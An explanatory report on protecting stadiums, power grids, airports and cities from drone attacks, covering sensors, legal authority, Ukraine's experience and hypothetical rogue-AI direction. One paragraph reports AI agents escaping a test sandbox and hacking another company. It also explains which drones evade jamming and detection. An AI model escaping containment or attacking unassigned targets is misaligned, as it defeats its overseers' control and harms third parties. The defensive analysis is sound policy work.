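# Protecting civilian infrastructure from drone attacks directed by AI

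## Drones, the sites they threaten and what AI direction means

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person on the ground may steer it by radio, or an onboard computer may fly a preloaded route. Hobbyists, film crews, farmers and police forces fly small drones. Armies and armed groups have turned the same machines, and larger ones made from similar parts, into weapons. Counter-drone defence is the equipment, people and rules for detecting unauthorised drones and stopping them. Armies developed much of it to protect soldiers and bases. Power plants, airports, stadiums and cities began using it later, and what they are allowed to use varies widely by country.

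Most drone defences at civilian sites today work best when a human pilot is nearby, but AI makes a nearby pilot less necessary. Small onboard computers can already guide a drone through the last stretch of an attack, and some researchers fear a "rogue AI", a system that pursues its own aims outside the control of its developers and operators. It is unclear how well existing defences would work against a drone attack by such a system, and the answer depends partly on basic facts about drones and the places they threaten.

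### Types of drone

A consumer quadcopter is a camera drone with four rotors that hovers by itself and takes little skill to fly. The Chinese company DJI has about 70 per cent of the world market, according to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute in Australia. First-person-view (FPV) drones were developed from racing quadcopters. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, which allows very precise flying but takes practice. A one-way attack drone is a small propeller aeroplane that destroys itself on its target. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds by the thousand and launches at Ukrainian cities.

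| Type | Example | Top speed | Range | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer quadcopter | DJI Mavic 4 Pro | about 87 km/h | over 30 km from the pilot | under $2,500 |
| FPV drone | Basic model from racing parts | over 160 km/h | about 20 km | under $500 |
| One-way attack drone | Shahed-136 | about 190 km/h | over 1,200 km | about $35,000 |

These are rough figures, and the Shahed's price is an outside estimate. The range column matters most for civilian sites. A quadcopter or FPV drone has to start fairly close to its target, so somebody has to bring it there. Watling and Bronk (2024), in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, write that most very small and cheap drones can reach a military base far from a front line only if someone has smuggled them in. A Shahed can fly in from another country, but launching Shaheds in large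 numbers takes a state or a well-supplied armed group.

### The defence chain

A defender has to finish five steps in time against any of these drones: detect it, track it, identify it, decide what to do, and stop it. Soldiers call such a sequence a kill chain, and versions differ. Kovar's *The CUAS/Nefarious UAS Kill Chain* lists detect, identify, locate, track and disable, with no separate step for the decision. At a civilian site, the decision needs its own step because the officer who sees the drone may have no legal power to interfere with it.

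The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, banned drones within three nautical miles (5.6 km) of the stadium for a National Football League (NFL) playoff game in Baltimore on January 11, 2025. A local man flew one directly over the stadium anyway. *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Operating Drone*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, gives the official account.

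The authorities did detect the drone, which is hard to do. Watling and Bronk explain that when operators set a conventional air-defence radar to register something so small and slow, it also shows many false returns. Counter-drone systems therefore combine several kinds of sensor. The US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* lists radar, cameras, microphones and receivers that pick up the radio link between a drone and its remote pilot.

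*Track.* State troopers and FBI agents followed the drone's movement over the stadium and then headed for the area where it landed.

*Identification* was the step that went worst. NFL security staff knew only that an unknown and unapproved drone was above a crowd, which Baltimore Fishbowl put at nearly 71,000. The drone was unregistered, and nobody in the stadium could have known that its pilot was taking photographs, about seven of them. A federal prosecutor in Texas described the same difficulty during the 2026 football World Cup, saying "we don't know what payload is on that" and adding that officers don't know the motive either, as quoted in AVweb's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response*. Most drone flights near infrastructure are probably harmless and legal, according to *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*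 (2025) from CISA, the US agency that advises such sites on security, so a defender who treats every drone as an attack will usually be wrong.

*Decide.* NFL security suspended the game. At the time, local police could detect drones, but only federal agencies had the authority to take them down (Capital News Service, 2025). Congress has since widened that authority.

Nobody stopped the drone. It landed, the pilot left before officers arrived, and investigators later traced him to his home. A judge gave him a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and a $500 fine. The intrusion ended harmlessly because the pilot wanted to take pictures.

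All five steps have to happen within a few minutes. At top speed a consumer quadcopter crosses that 5.6 km ring in just under four minutes and an FPV drone in about two, and a sensor may not detect either one at the edge. At another Baltimore playoff game, in January 2024, a drone had been flying for about two minutes before security staff judged it a threat and stopped play, according to PetaPixel's *Man Who Stopped AFC Championship with Illegal Drone Charged by FBI* (2024). Skores reported for CNN, in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, that a man in Houston made an illegal two-minute flight on the opening day of the 2026 World Cup.

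The World Cup also showed how much faster authorities can respond to drones when they prepare. By Skores's count, the FBI had seized more than 500 drones before the tournament ended. In Atlanta, a command post detected a drone near a fan festival, tracking equipment gave agents the operator's exact coordinates, and they found him there. A local pilot told reporters for WSB-TV's *FIFA World Cup* (2026) that a friend had been filming a building site more than a mile from the stadium, and that within minutes 20 FBI agents had arrived on golf carts and taken the drone.

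These are good results against careless people, who account for nearly all the published cases, such as someone filming a church or shooting property footage for a partner. Agents on the ground found the person holding the controller, who then landed the drone. This method has been unreliable elsewhere. Paterson and Khalil cite about 350 drone intrusions at 100 US military installations in 2024, whose operators the authorities could not identify after weeks of investigation. The method cannot stop a drone that has no pilot nearby.

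### What each kind of site stands to lose

A drone attack on a power plant or substation could damage equipment and cut off power to everyone who depends on it. Few people work at these sites, so most of the harm would be to people elsewhere, and it would last until the equipment was repaired. In 2024 US authorities arrested a man in Tennessee for plotting to destroy a Nashville power station with an armed drone. Paterson and Khalil describe this case and count at least 57 drone incursions over two dozen US nuclear sites between 2015 and 2019. An incursion is much less serious than an attack, but the number suggests that drones routinely enter airspace that is supposed to be closed to them.

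A drone near an airport runway can halt traffic without hitting anything, because a collision with an airliner could be catastrophic and airport managers will not rely on the drone's pilot to avoid one. A false alarm can therefore disrupt an airport as much as a real drone. Drone incursions shut down major London airports in 2018 and 2019, and in 2025 many European airports had to ground flights after repeated intrusions.

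A drone over a full stadium endangers tens of thousands of people who sit close together and cannot leave quickly. Panic could hurt them even if the drone carried nothing. The crowd also limits the defence, because any drone the defenders bring down may land on someone. But a stadium is easier to protect than a power plant in one respect, because the danger lasts only a few hours on dates known in advance, while a power plant needs watching every hour of the year.

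A city has no fence and no single thing to guard. Drone attacks can destroy homes, cut off heating and electricity, and kill people, often bit by bit over months, as nightly barrages of one-way attack drones have done in Ukrainian cities. A drone that misses its target in a city will probably hit something else, while one that misses over open country may do no harm.

Outside war zones, recent incidents have mostly been nuisance flights and plots that police broke up before anyone launched a drone. Paterson and Khalil describe several of these plots, including a plan to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix. The plots are evidence that some people want to carry out drone attacks, but they provide very little evidence about whether counter-drone equipment would have worked, because no drones were launched.

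### Three meanings of "AI-directed"

News reports use phrases such as "AI-directed" or "fully autonomous" for situations that have little in common except the use of a computer. It is more useful to classify these situations by whether a person or an AI chose the aim of the attack.

With **onboard autonomy under a human order**, a person decides what to attack, and a computer on the drone handles navigation or picks out the target at the end. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, Kramer (2026) reported for *The New York Times*. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone towards that gas station and that its AI then selected a target by itself on the final stretch. The Insider, which summarised their findings,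 adds that the system had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and never reached the tanks.

Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, called the drone "entirely AI-led". Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, meaning that no person approved the final strike. That description fits only the last part of the flight, because people chose the gas station as the target.

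Other cases have the same structure. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's confirmation that, about two years earlier, ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. Although frighteningly loose, those instructions were still an order. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) describes a Swedish drone that depended on a map people had drawn for it.

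**A general AI model that pilots or tasks drones for a person.** A general model is the kind of system behind a chatbot or a software agent, trained for many tasks, not just flying. A person states a goal, and the model works out which drones should go where, or steers them itself. The closest military use in these accounts is choosing targets. Yildirim quotes a joint statement in which Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital-rights group, object to armed forces using large language models to generate and rank targets. Researchers have begun to measure how well such models can fly drones.

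The AI model directing a drone may run on a computer far away, in which case its instructions have to reach the drone over some link. A drone can therefore be directed by AI and still use a radio link, or have no radio link and not be directed by AI, so defenders have to consider both properties.

An attack is AI-directed in the strict sense only when **a rogue AI, not a person, decides what to attack** and then controls the drones or assigns them tasks. No such attack is on the public record. As of September 2026, every drone attack that the press had called fully autonomous had begun with a human order.

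The closest precedent for an AI system choosing its own drone target is a cyberattack. In the summer of 2026, two experimental OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The break-in grew out of a hacking exercise that people had set, so *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) somewhat overstates the case when it treats the incident as AI going rogue of its own volition. The incident is still relevant to drones because the agents picked a real victim that nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack.

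AI direction may make no difference to a radar at the edge of a stadium, because the same quadcopter at the same height gives the same echo whoever or whatever sent it. It would, however, limit what police can do. They can arrest a human planner, eavesdrop on one or deter one with the threat of prison, and arrests stopped the foiled plots. With a rogue AI, those tools would work only on the people it had persuaded, paid or deceived into helping, if there were any.

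### Point defence

The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) defines point defence as the protection of limited areas, normally around vital parts of a force or an installation. Each site has its own sensors and means of stopping attacks. The alternative is to defend a whole region in depth, as Ukraine does with mobile groups that shoot at drones as they fly towards their targets. Watling and Bronk estimate that this takes around 50,000 people.

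No stadium or power company could organise anything like that, so point defence is the natural comparison for protecting single civilian sites. Like an air base, a power plant stays in one place, has a known boundary, and can house heavy equipment that draws a lot of electricity. Armed forces have also thought hard about how to guard such places. Watling and Bronk estimate that a minimum workable point defence needs between three or four platforms (vehicles or mounts that carry the equipment) and a company of nine to twelve.

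Watling and Bronk judge that even an army with a defence budget would need too much money and too many people to defend every location an enemy might attack. Paterson and Khalil reach a similar view about civilian sites, because each system covers only a small area and someone has to watch it constantly. Point defence is also prone to saturation. If more drones arrive at once than the defenders can deal with, the rest get through, however well the equipment handles them one at a time.

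Civilian sites have less authority than military bases to stop a drone. A base commander can receive authority to shoot, but private owners in the United States may generally use only passive detection, according to the Department of Defense. CISA advises them to consult a lawyer before doing even that, because some detection systems may break federal law. Domestic air bases are less constrained, but the Air Force warns that coordination among local, state and federal agencies can delay their response unless commanders have settled the arrangements in advance.

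## Three views on whether civilian sites can be defended

Many American officials see the shortage of legal authority as the main problem with civilian drone defence. They think the equipment works and more people should be allowed to use it. Some researchers find this far too hopeful. They expect small drones that fly themselves to defeat most of the equipment, and they doubt that any amount of legal authority would make it possible to protect a whole city. People who run or study power grids often assume that some attacks will succeed whatever the defenders do, and they want money for walls, spare parts and repair crews.

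The three groups seldom argue with one another directly, partly because they picture different attacks, though none built its case around a rogue AI. A sheriff asking for new powers usually pictures one drone over a stadium or a prison. The researchers fear large numbers of drones loose in a city, and grid operators worry about a saboteur or a hostile state damaging equipment at one of several thousand sites.

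### The case for more authority, operators and money

The case that civilian sites can be defended starts with the drones already brought down at sporting events. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the authorities had so far brought down more than 60 drones at the World Cup, 12 at the golf in Augusta and eight during Formula 1 racing, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026). In *Playbook or Rental?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the counter-drone technology "proven", citing takedowns at recent sporting events. Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with more than 30 company executives, officials and drone experts for a Reuters report, *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*,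 and concluded that the technology is maturing faster than the rules on who may use it.

The next premise is that the equipment suits the drones that defenders face. CSIS describes the most likely threat at the World Cup as "carelessness at volume", meaning hobbyists who want photographs. A hobbyist's drone normally has a radio link, which a defender with the right equipment can take over.

If the tools work and suit the usual threat, the remaining problem is that too few people are allowed to use them. In 2018 Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments the power to stop drones, but did not extend it to state and local police. By CSIS's count, stadiums and other venues have since asked the two departments for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times. At a May 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Against Drones* (2026), Senator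 Chuck Grassley said, "Federal law enforcement can't be everywhere all at once." Jennifer Daskal, a deputy homeland security adviser under President Biden, told the same hearing that state and local officials were "wholly dependent on limited Federal support".

State governors and private companies both complain about legal limits on countering drones. In the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*, Governors Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, a Republican, and Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, blamed federal law for hindering the states. John Junell, the security chief of the concert company Live Nation Entertainment, told Congress that the company had no authority to counter drones and that the police often lacked both the authority and the means. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026) collects his testimony and similar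 testimony from sheriffs and police chiefs.

The obvious remedy is to give people already at the site the legal authority to stop drones. Congress took a large step toward this in December 2025, when it adopted the provisions of the *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), which gave trained state and local officers that authority. Two Democrats and two Republicans had sponsored the Senate bill.

Some lawmakers want to go further. *Burlison Introduces Bill to Expand Counter-Drone Authority* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026) describes the representative's proposal for a three-year pilot programme for up to 4,000 police agencies. Senator Tom Cotton's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, now before the U.S. Congress, would extend limited powers to some private operators under federal oversight. Cotton said in a statement to CBS News that hospitals, power plants and water works "can't remain sitting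 ducks". The bill's findings state that private owners "lack clear statutory authority" to detect, track and stop drones by themselves.

European governments have chosen the same approach. France passed a law in August 2026 that lets approved operators of important sites jam and shoot down drones nearby. When Austria announced similar plans a month later, its defence minister, Klaudia Tanner, said the state could not protect every site on its own.

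Authority is of little use without trained people, and there are few of them. CSIS reports that the FBI's counter-drone school in Alabama had certified about 60 state and local officers for the entire World Cup, and Mullin told Congress that more people want to attend than the school can take. Funding is also uneven. Congress voted $500 million in 2025 to help state and local police detect and track drones, but the grant that paid for the World Cup cities' equipment ends in September 2028 and pays for no upkeep after that. Captain Troy Wilson of the Texas Rangers told senators that the state police's 12 drone sensors covered just 14 per cent of the Texas border with Mexico. On this view, more money would close such gaps without any new invention.

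Finally, defenders lack coordination. Eight of the 22 components of Mullin's department run their own counter-drone measures, and Mullin was considering a joint task force. In the American Foreign Policy Council's *We've Lost Control of Our Air Space* (2025), Smith and Garretson blame "fragmented jurisdiction" for delays across the government. For example, the armed forces are allowed to defend their own bases but not the power plants those bases depend on.

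Smith and Garretson's main example deserves some caution. They write that the mysterious drones people reported in large numbers in New Jersey in late 2024 outmanoeuvred police equipment. Daskal, who was in the White House at the time, told senators that federal investigators found no sign of malicious activity. Many of the "drones" were aeroplanes and helicopters, and others were drones flying legally. The Trump administration came to a similar conclusion in January 2025. Daskal's account is more credible, and it implies that nobody outflew the police. But the authorities had no quick way to find out what was in the sky. The first reports came on November 19, and federal agencies did not announce until December 12 that they had no evidence of a threat. That delay is still an argument for better sensors and clearer responsibilities.

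A bigger difficulty is that the successes came against people who were not attacking anyone. CSIS, which accepts only part of the official case, notes that the American command arrangements have so far faced only hobbyists. It also lists problems that no law can remove, including the danger of debris falling on a crowd and the need for jamming to compete with the crowd's own phones and radios. Officials running the World Cup's air defence estimated that they had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide how to respond.

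Mullin made a more damaging concession, telling the subcommittee that current technology can deal with hobbyists but that officers can bring down a drone guided by fibre-optic cable only by kinetic means, that is, by physical contact. The pilot steers such a drone through a thin cable that trails behind it, so there is no radio link to jam or take over. Mullin saw this as a reason to seek wider powers, since kinetic defence raises questions about aviation safety and damage on the ground. But officers could have every power they ask for and still lack a safe way to use it above a crowd. The admission carries some weight because most witnesses in these hearings were asking for powers or funds for their own organisations and had little reason to dwell on drones they could not stop.

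Permission to stop drones may not be enough for private companies either. Poland already lets designated security units at energy sites destroy or take control of intruding drones. Yet two people at energy transmission companies on NATO's eastern flank told Rugamer and colleagues that they needed more assurance, perhaps a court ruling, about who is responsible if a falling drone injures someone. Without that assurance, operators might be reluctant to use their powers.

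### The case that cities cannot be shielded

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gives the fullest statement of the pessimistic view. The essay is about small, fully autonomous drones that rogue states and terrorist groups might use in large numbers against the people of a city.

Choussat accepts that today's defences stop many drones. By the essay's figures, 75 per cent of some types never reach their targets. But Choussat argues that these defences work by exploiting a drone's need for a human pilot, a radio link or a satellite signal, which later designs could eliminate. Every successful jammer gives engineers another reason to build drones that can do without the signal it blocks. Choussat compares this to bacteria developing resistance after too much exposure to antibiotics.

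Human pilots still fly most of the small drones in Ukraine, although both armies want drones that jamming can't stop. A sceptic might conclude that full autonomy is not yet within reach. Choussat replies that soldiers have harder problems than terrorists do. A military drone has to spare its own side's troops, see through camouflage and decoys, and damage armoured vehicles, and people are still better at those judgements. An attacker who does not care which civilians die needs very little of that skill, so the scarcity of fully autonomous weapons at the front is weak evidence about what is possible against a city.

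The essay then reviews the available defences and argues that each is inadequate. It starts with jamming because that has been the most important anti-drone tool of the war in Ukraine. Jamming already fails against fibre-optic drones, which can fly up to 40 kilometres on their cable and have no radio link to attack. It would also fail against a drone that makes all its decisions on board.

This does not quite follow, because a drone without a pilot may still rely on satellites to know where it is, and defenders can jam or imitate the satellite signal. A drone escapes jamming only if it needs neither a pilot nor satellites. A reader raised the problem of satellite navigation on the discussion forum LessWrong, where Choussat also posted the essay, as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*.

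That leaves physical interception, which Choussat regards as expensive and full of blind spots. Defenders can easily spend more on stopping a small drone than the drone cost. Armies therefore tend to save their interceptors for larger machines on predictable routes, such as Shaheds, and shoot at small drones as a last resort. Very small drones are also hard to pick out on radar. In cities, buildings block the view as well, and a missed shot may hit a bystander or a home.

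A LessWrong reader asked why the essay had left out interceptor drones, which are cheap drones built to catch or ram other drones and seem a natural way around the cost problem. Another reader answered that the defender needs interceptors ready everywhere, while the attacker needs drones in only one place. The defender also has to avoid harming civilians and friendly drones. Choussat agreed, and added that chasing something that can move as well as the pursuer is inherently inefficient, so the defender would need either more drones than the attacker or better ones. The reader who raised the imbalance was less pessimistic, and thought wealthy countries could probably achieve something with enough effort.

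The essay describes barriers and pulse weapons as the most effective tools against autonomous drones. Ukraine has hung nets over miles of road and parts of some cities. A pulse weapon damages the electronics of every drone within its reach at once, which makes it attractive against large groups of drones. Choussat calls both tools "locally effective". But defenders have to install them before an attack, which gives the attacker time to study them, and covering an inhabited city would take an enormous number of them. Walls also weaken the pulse, so it would be much less effective once drones had spread out among buildings.

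The last premise concerns supply. Choussat thinks that governments unable to stop drones in the air should not expect to keep them out of the wrong hands either. Governments try to do this with nuclear material, but Choussat argues that drones are simple machines built from parts that ordinary consumer products also use. Sanctions have not kept such parts from Russia. Drones also have so many legitimate uses that there is no obvious point at which a government could step in.

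The essay's conclusion is narrower than its alarming tone might suggest. Choussat allows that states may be able to secure individual targets such as military bases and political offices. Cities are harder to defend because they are open enough to leave people exposed and dense enough to obstruct defenders. The argument doesn't rule out a well-equipped team guarding one stadium for an afternoon, but Choussat rejects the hope that enough such teams could protect a whole country.

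The best-supported part of Choussat's essay is the one about radio links, and Mullin, who is not a pessimist, says much the same about fibre-guided drones. The rest is mostly reasoning from general principles. No one has carried out an attack of this kind, and the essay cites no trial in which defenders tried to protect a built-up area from autonomous drones. The essay is also vague about timing. Choussat writes that it matters much less whether such swarms become widely available in five, ten or 15 years than whether anyone has prepared for them, but the difference matters a good deal to a city deciding what to buy next year.

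The most doubtful step is the assumption that better autonomy will help attackers more than defenders. One LessWrong reader compared drones to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made every older one obsolete in 1906. Other navies soon built their own, and Germany turned to submarines, which the British then learned to counter. The reader expects a similar back-and-forth with drones, in which the technology that guides a cheap attacking drone also guides a cheap interceptor. This objection is strong for a single site but weaker for a whole city, because defenders would still have to station interceptors in a great many places, even if each one were cheaper.

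Several other commenters on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* doubted that an attack was likely more than they doubted the argument about defence. They point out that such a weapon would take repeated testing, that terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers, that intelligence services are good at catching plots with many participants, and that terrorists have simpler ways to kill. Choussat replied that once major armies were mass-producing autonomous drones, terrorists could buy or smuggle them and would not have to invent anything. Long-range drones were also expensive to develop at first, and now the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, launch Shaheds. Both sides have a point about how likely an attack is, but a city would be no easier to defend once the drones were in the air.

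### The case for hardening and repair

Leonhard Birnbaum, chief executive of E.ON, Europe's largest operator of energy grids, told an industry conference in September 2026 that the company could not put guards at every one of its 2,720 substations. Germany's energy regulator would not cover the cost in any case. Birnbaum advised companies to stop trying to shield themselves completely and to prepare for attacks that succeed, according to Claims Journal's *Europe Energy Chief Warns of Growing Risk of Attacks on Infrastructure* (2026). He had compared the problem to burglary a few months earlier, in an interview in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Eon-Chef*. The police advise householders to make burglary difficult but never tell them to make it impossible, because nobody can.

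Besides the number of sites, the case rests on the premise that even a strong defence lets some attacks through. The evidence comes from Ukraine. Jack Watling, co-author of the RUSI study on protecting military bases, and Darya Dolzikova examined the country's power system in 2024 in RUSI's *Fighting for the Light*. They judged that air defence alone would not keep substations and other critical equipment from damage, because Russia could plan complex strikes to get around it. Air defence did make each strike harder to prepare, so Russia could hit fewer targets, and less often. In their words, it "limits damage and buys time".

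A third premise is that people depend on services and can do without much of the equipment that provides them if the right part survives. Ukraine needs between 15 and 18 gigawatts of electricity in winter, but according to RUSI, heating, water and sewage for the urban population (more than two thirds of the country) take less than two. A government that could guarantee that small share could keep its cities habitable through very heavy losses elsewhere. Watling and Dolzikova therefore wanted small gas-fired generators in many towns to power these services while crews repaired the main grid.

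The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, drew ten lessons from Ukraine in *Energy System Resilience* (2026). Several of them describe ways to reduce both the damage from a drone that gets through and the time people spend without power. Many small power sources are harder to target than a few large ones and easier to restore. Standard equipment, stockpiles of spares and trained emergency teams shorten repairs. Physical protection, from nets to concrete shelters, forces an attacker to use more or better weapons on each target.

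Unlike jammers and interceptors, hardening is useful even if no drone ever attacks. The IEA notes that many forms of physical protection work against natural hazards as well as deliberate attack, and that resilience costs less to plan from the start than to add later. The attacks on German grids in the year before Birnbaum's interview were mostly suspected or known arson. One fire disabled a substation in Reutlingen, and after each of two attacks in Berlin, the city needed several days to restore power fully. The operators needed spares and repair crews, and counter-drone equipment would not have helped against any of these attacks.

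Walls are also attractive against AI-directed drones in particular because they do not have to detect or identify a drone, and nobody needs legal permission to use them during an attack. The protection they give does not depend on whether the drone has a radio link or who sent it.

Some governments are acting on these ideas. Lithuania is building a fortified substation near the Russian border, and Rugamer and colleagues report that the Baltic states and Poland plan bunkers, anti-drone nets and stocks of hard-to-replace equipment. Executives and energy analysts told Rugamer's team that Europe's utilities had spent years preparing to restore service after a disruption. Powers to shoot down drones would be new to these companies.

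RUSI and the IEA both support combining hardening with interception, so the evidence from Ukraine, as it stands, does not show that hardening should come first. RUSI calls more air defence the "foremost requirement" for Ukraine's energy security. It also recommends shelters, generators and spare transformers, because Ukraine's partners were unlikely to supply enough air defence to protect the whole grid. The IEA treats hardening and defence as parts of a single lesson. The claim that effort should go first to preparing for damage fits Birnbaum's case better. E.ON has few alternatives because it has thousands of scattered sites and, in Germany, stopping drones is still a job for the police.

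Resilience has not spared Ukrainians great hardship. In January 2026 the country had about 11 gigawatts of capacity to meet a demand of 18, and some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours a day or more. Russia was firing missiles as well as drones, and the winter was unusually harsh. The outages might have been worse without the earlier work, though it is hard to say by how much. Resilience also protects services better than it protects people, since spare transformers do not help a crowd in a stadium or passengers on an airliner about to land.

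### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the quarrel disappears once it is clear which site and which attacker each person means. What remains comes down to five questions.

Mullin says that stopping a drone that has no radio link takes kinetic means, and CSIS says that kinetic means are dangerous over a crowd. The one kinetic system that the World Cup organisers are publicly known to have chosen is meant to avoid that danger by catching a drone in a tethered net and towing it away. If such systems work reliably against fast drones that are trying to reach a target, autonomy threatens single sites much less than Choussat's essay implies. If they do not, wider legal powers would mostly let more officers use tools that fail against the most worrying drones.

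**Can someone with authority act in time?** The sponsors of the American laws expect to save seconds by letting an officer on the spot decide. Rear Admiral Gregory Newkirk, who helps plan the defence of US airspace, said after an exercise in January 2026 that the aim was to avoid a crisis with agencies "looking around the room" for whoever was in charge. Even with full authority, that officer would have to judge within about 90 seconds whether a drone was dangerous, and might still worry about the consequences of being wrong.

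**How many drones can a defence handle, and at what price?** Nearly all the American successes involved drones arriving one at a time. CSIS reports that Ukrainian defenders shot down more than three quarters of the drones in one recent attack, and it credits the operators' skill more than the hardware. That result might be acceptable for a power grid with spare capacity, but if the same share of drones got through to a full stadium, it could be a disaster. Cost matters just as much, since a defence that is affordable against ten drones may not be against a thousand.

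Utilities can spend their next million dollars on sensors, interceptors, shelters or spare transformers, and the best choice depends on how much harm each would prevent for that money. Airports and stadiums have fewer options, because very little of what they need to protect can wait for repairs.

**What would a rogue AI change?** The more reassuring replies to Choussat rest on human weaknesses: terrorists have few good engineers, conspirators get caught, and armed groups with territory to lose fear retaliation. An AI system might have plenty of engineering skill and no territory, so these replies do not settle how a rogue AI would change the threat. Records of careless hobbyists provide almost no evidence about it either. But an AI would have to rely on people or companies to assemble a drone, charge it and carry it to within range, and they might notice.

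## How drones are detected and stopped, with and without a radio link

Most counter-drone equipment at civilian sites depends on a radio link to find or stop a drone. Radar, cameras and microphones can detect a drone that has no radio link, but stopping it usually takes physical force, and most tools for that are dangerous to use above a crowd.

Security agencies call a drone "dark" when radio sensors cannot recognise it. *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a set of slides from the US Department of Homeland Security's test laboratory, uses the term both for a drone that flies autonomously and for one whose radio signal is merely unfamiliar. Engineers can record an unfamiliar signal and add it to the equipment's library, but they have nothing to record from a drone that sends and receives nothing by radio, not even satellite signals. This report calls that kind a "silent drone".

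### Finding the drone

A radio receiver picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot and compares them with a library of known drones. A match can identify the model and often shows where the pilot is. Receivers are good value, which helps explain why they are so common. *Defending Airports from UAS*, a 2020 survey, counted at least 545 counter-drone products. Just over half of the systems relied on a single sensor, usually a radio scanner.

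To build a library of drone signals, Huaxia Wang's team at Rowan University in New Jersey records different drones flying over the campus every week, according to gHale (2026), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure from Drones*. It also records in different weather and before, during and after events, because the background noise changes. Airports are especially noisy. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019) lists power lines, light fittings, mobile-phone equipment and two-way radios among the sources of interference, and warns that reflections from large aircraft can make a drone appear to be in the wrong place.

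Crowds shorten the range at which a receiver can pick up a drone's radio signal. DHS found that radio noise inside a stadium typically rises by about 10 decibels during a big event, a tenfold increase in power. Because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, DHS estimates that the receiver keeps only about 30 per cent of its range. Placing receivers outside the venue, away from phone masts, avoids part of the loss.

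US rules require most drones to broadcast Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate that gives the drone's identity and position, and the position of its pilot or take-off point. A receiver can read the broadcast without a library of control signals. False alarms are rare because the drone identifies itself, but the broadcast does not reveal the pilot's intentions, and the receiver cannot detect a drone that does not broadcast. Remote ID is therefore most useful for quickly ruling out harmless flights.

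Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. It locates a drone in three dimensions whether or not the drone has a radio link, so it is the most important sensor against drones without one. Its weakness is false alarms, because birds and rain also return echoes. *Emerging UAS and Counter-UAS Technologies* (Brooks, 2019), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, follows a slide labelled "Slight Rain" with a picture of a radar screen listing 111 targets, and then the question of which, if any, is a real drone. One radar that DHS tested used machine learning to sort drones from other objects and classified correctly in only 20 of 132 cases.

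Cameras record visible light or heat. Their great advantage is that a person can look at the picture and judge what is there. They are poor at searching an empty sky, so another sensor normally has to point them in the right direction. The FAA warns that a bird or an airliner crossing the picture can then draw the camera away from the drone. Distance also limits cameras. Brooks estimates that a drone must cover eight pixels of the image before a person can recognise it as a threat. Sandia was working on software that analyses how the image flickers over time and needs only three pixels.

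Microphones detect drones by the sound of their rotors, so they work without a clear view of the drone and even when it transmits no radio signal. But their range is short, wind interferes with them, and they give the drone's direction but not its distance.

None of these sensors can determine a pilot's intent, as the FAA points out, but combining them reduces false alarms. In an example from DHS, radar and microphones detect a drone that radio receivers missed and automatically point a camera at it, so an operator can check it before anyone reacts.

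### How sensors performed in field tests

Manufacturers claim detection ranges of up to about 10 km for radars and 50 km for one radio receiver. Independent results are more modest. DHS tested sensors at several events between 2021 and 2025 and published detailed figures for a few of them without naming the products.

| Measure | Short-range radar | Radio receiver | Small radar paired with the receiver |
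|---|---|---|---|
| Flights on which it located the drone at least once | 65% | 73% | 53% |
| Share of the time in view that it kept locating the drone | 54% | 37% | 6% |
| Median time to locate the drone once in view | 31 seconds | 3 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Greatest distance | 4.9 km | 4.5 km | 1.2 km |

Each sensor missed the drone entirely on at least a quarter of its flights. The radio receiver typically detected the drone much sooner than the other sensors, although some far slower detections raised its average to 69 seconds. Against a drone without a radio link, a defender therefore loses the sensor that usually gives the earliest warning. DHS published no separate figures for such drones, but radar should detect them about as well as others of the same size, since the echo does not depend on the link.

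Obstacles affected detection as much as the equipment did. In the first radar's test, the drone was in the radar's line of sight for only 39 per cent of the flying time, and the radar located it for 21 per cent of the flying time. DHS now uses laser-measured height maps of cities to find the rooftops with the best view around a stadium. Owners can improve a sensor's view by placing it well, without buying a better sensor.

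In another DHS test, a rotating radar detected the drone on 67 of 112 opportunities, and the radar's linked camera detected it on 57. The radar tracked the drone for 17 per cent of the observed time, and the camera tracked it for 7 per cent. This performance is often good enough to raise an alarm, but aiming a weapon or a net requires a continuous track.

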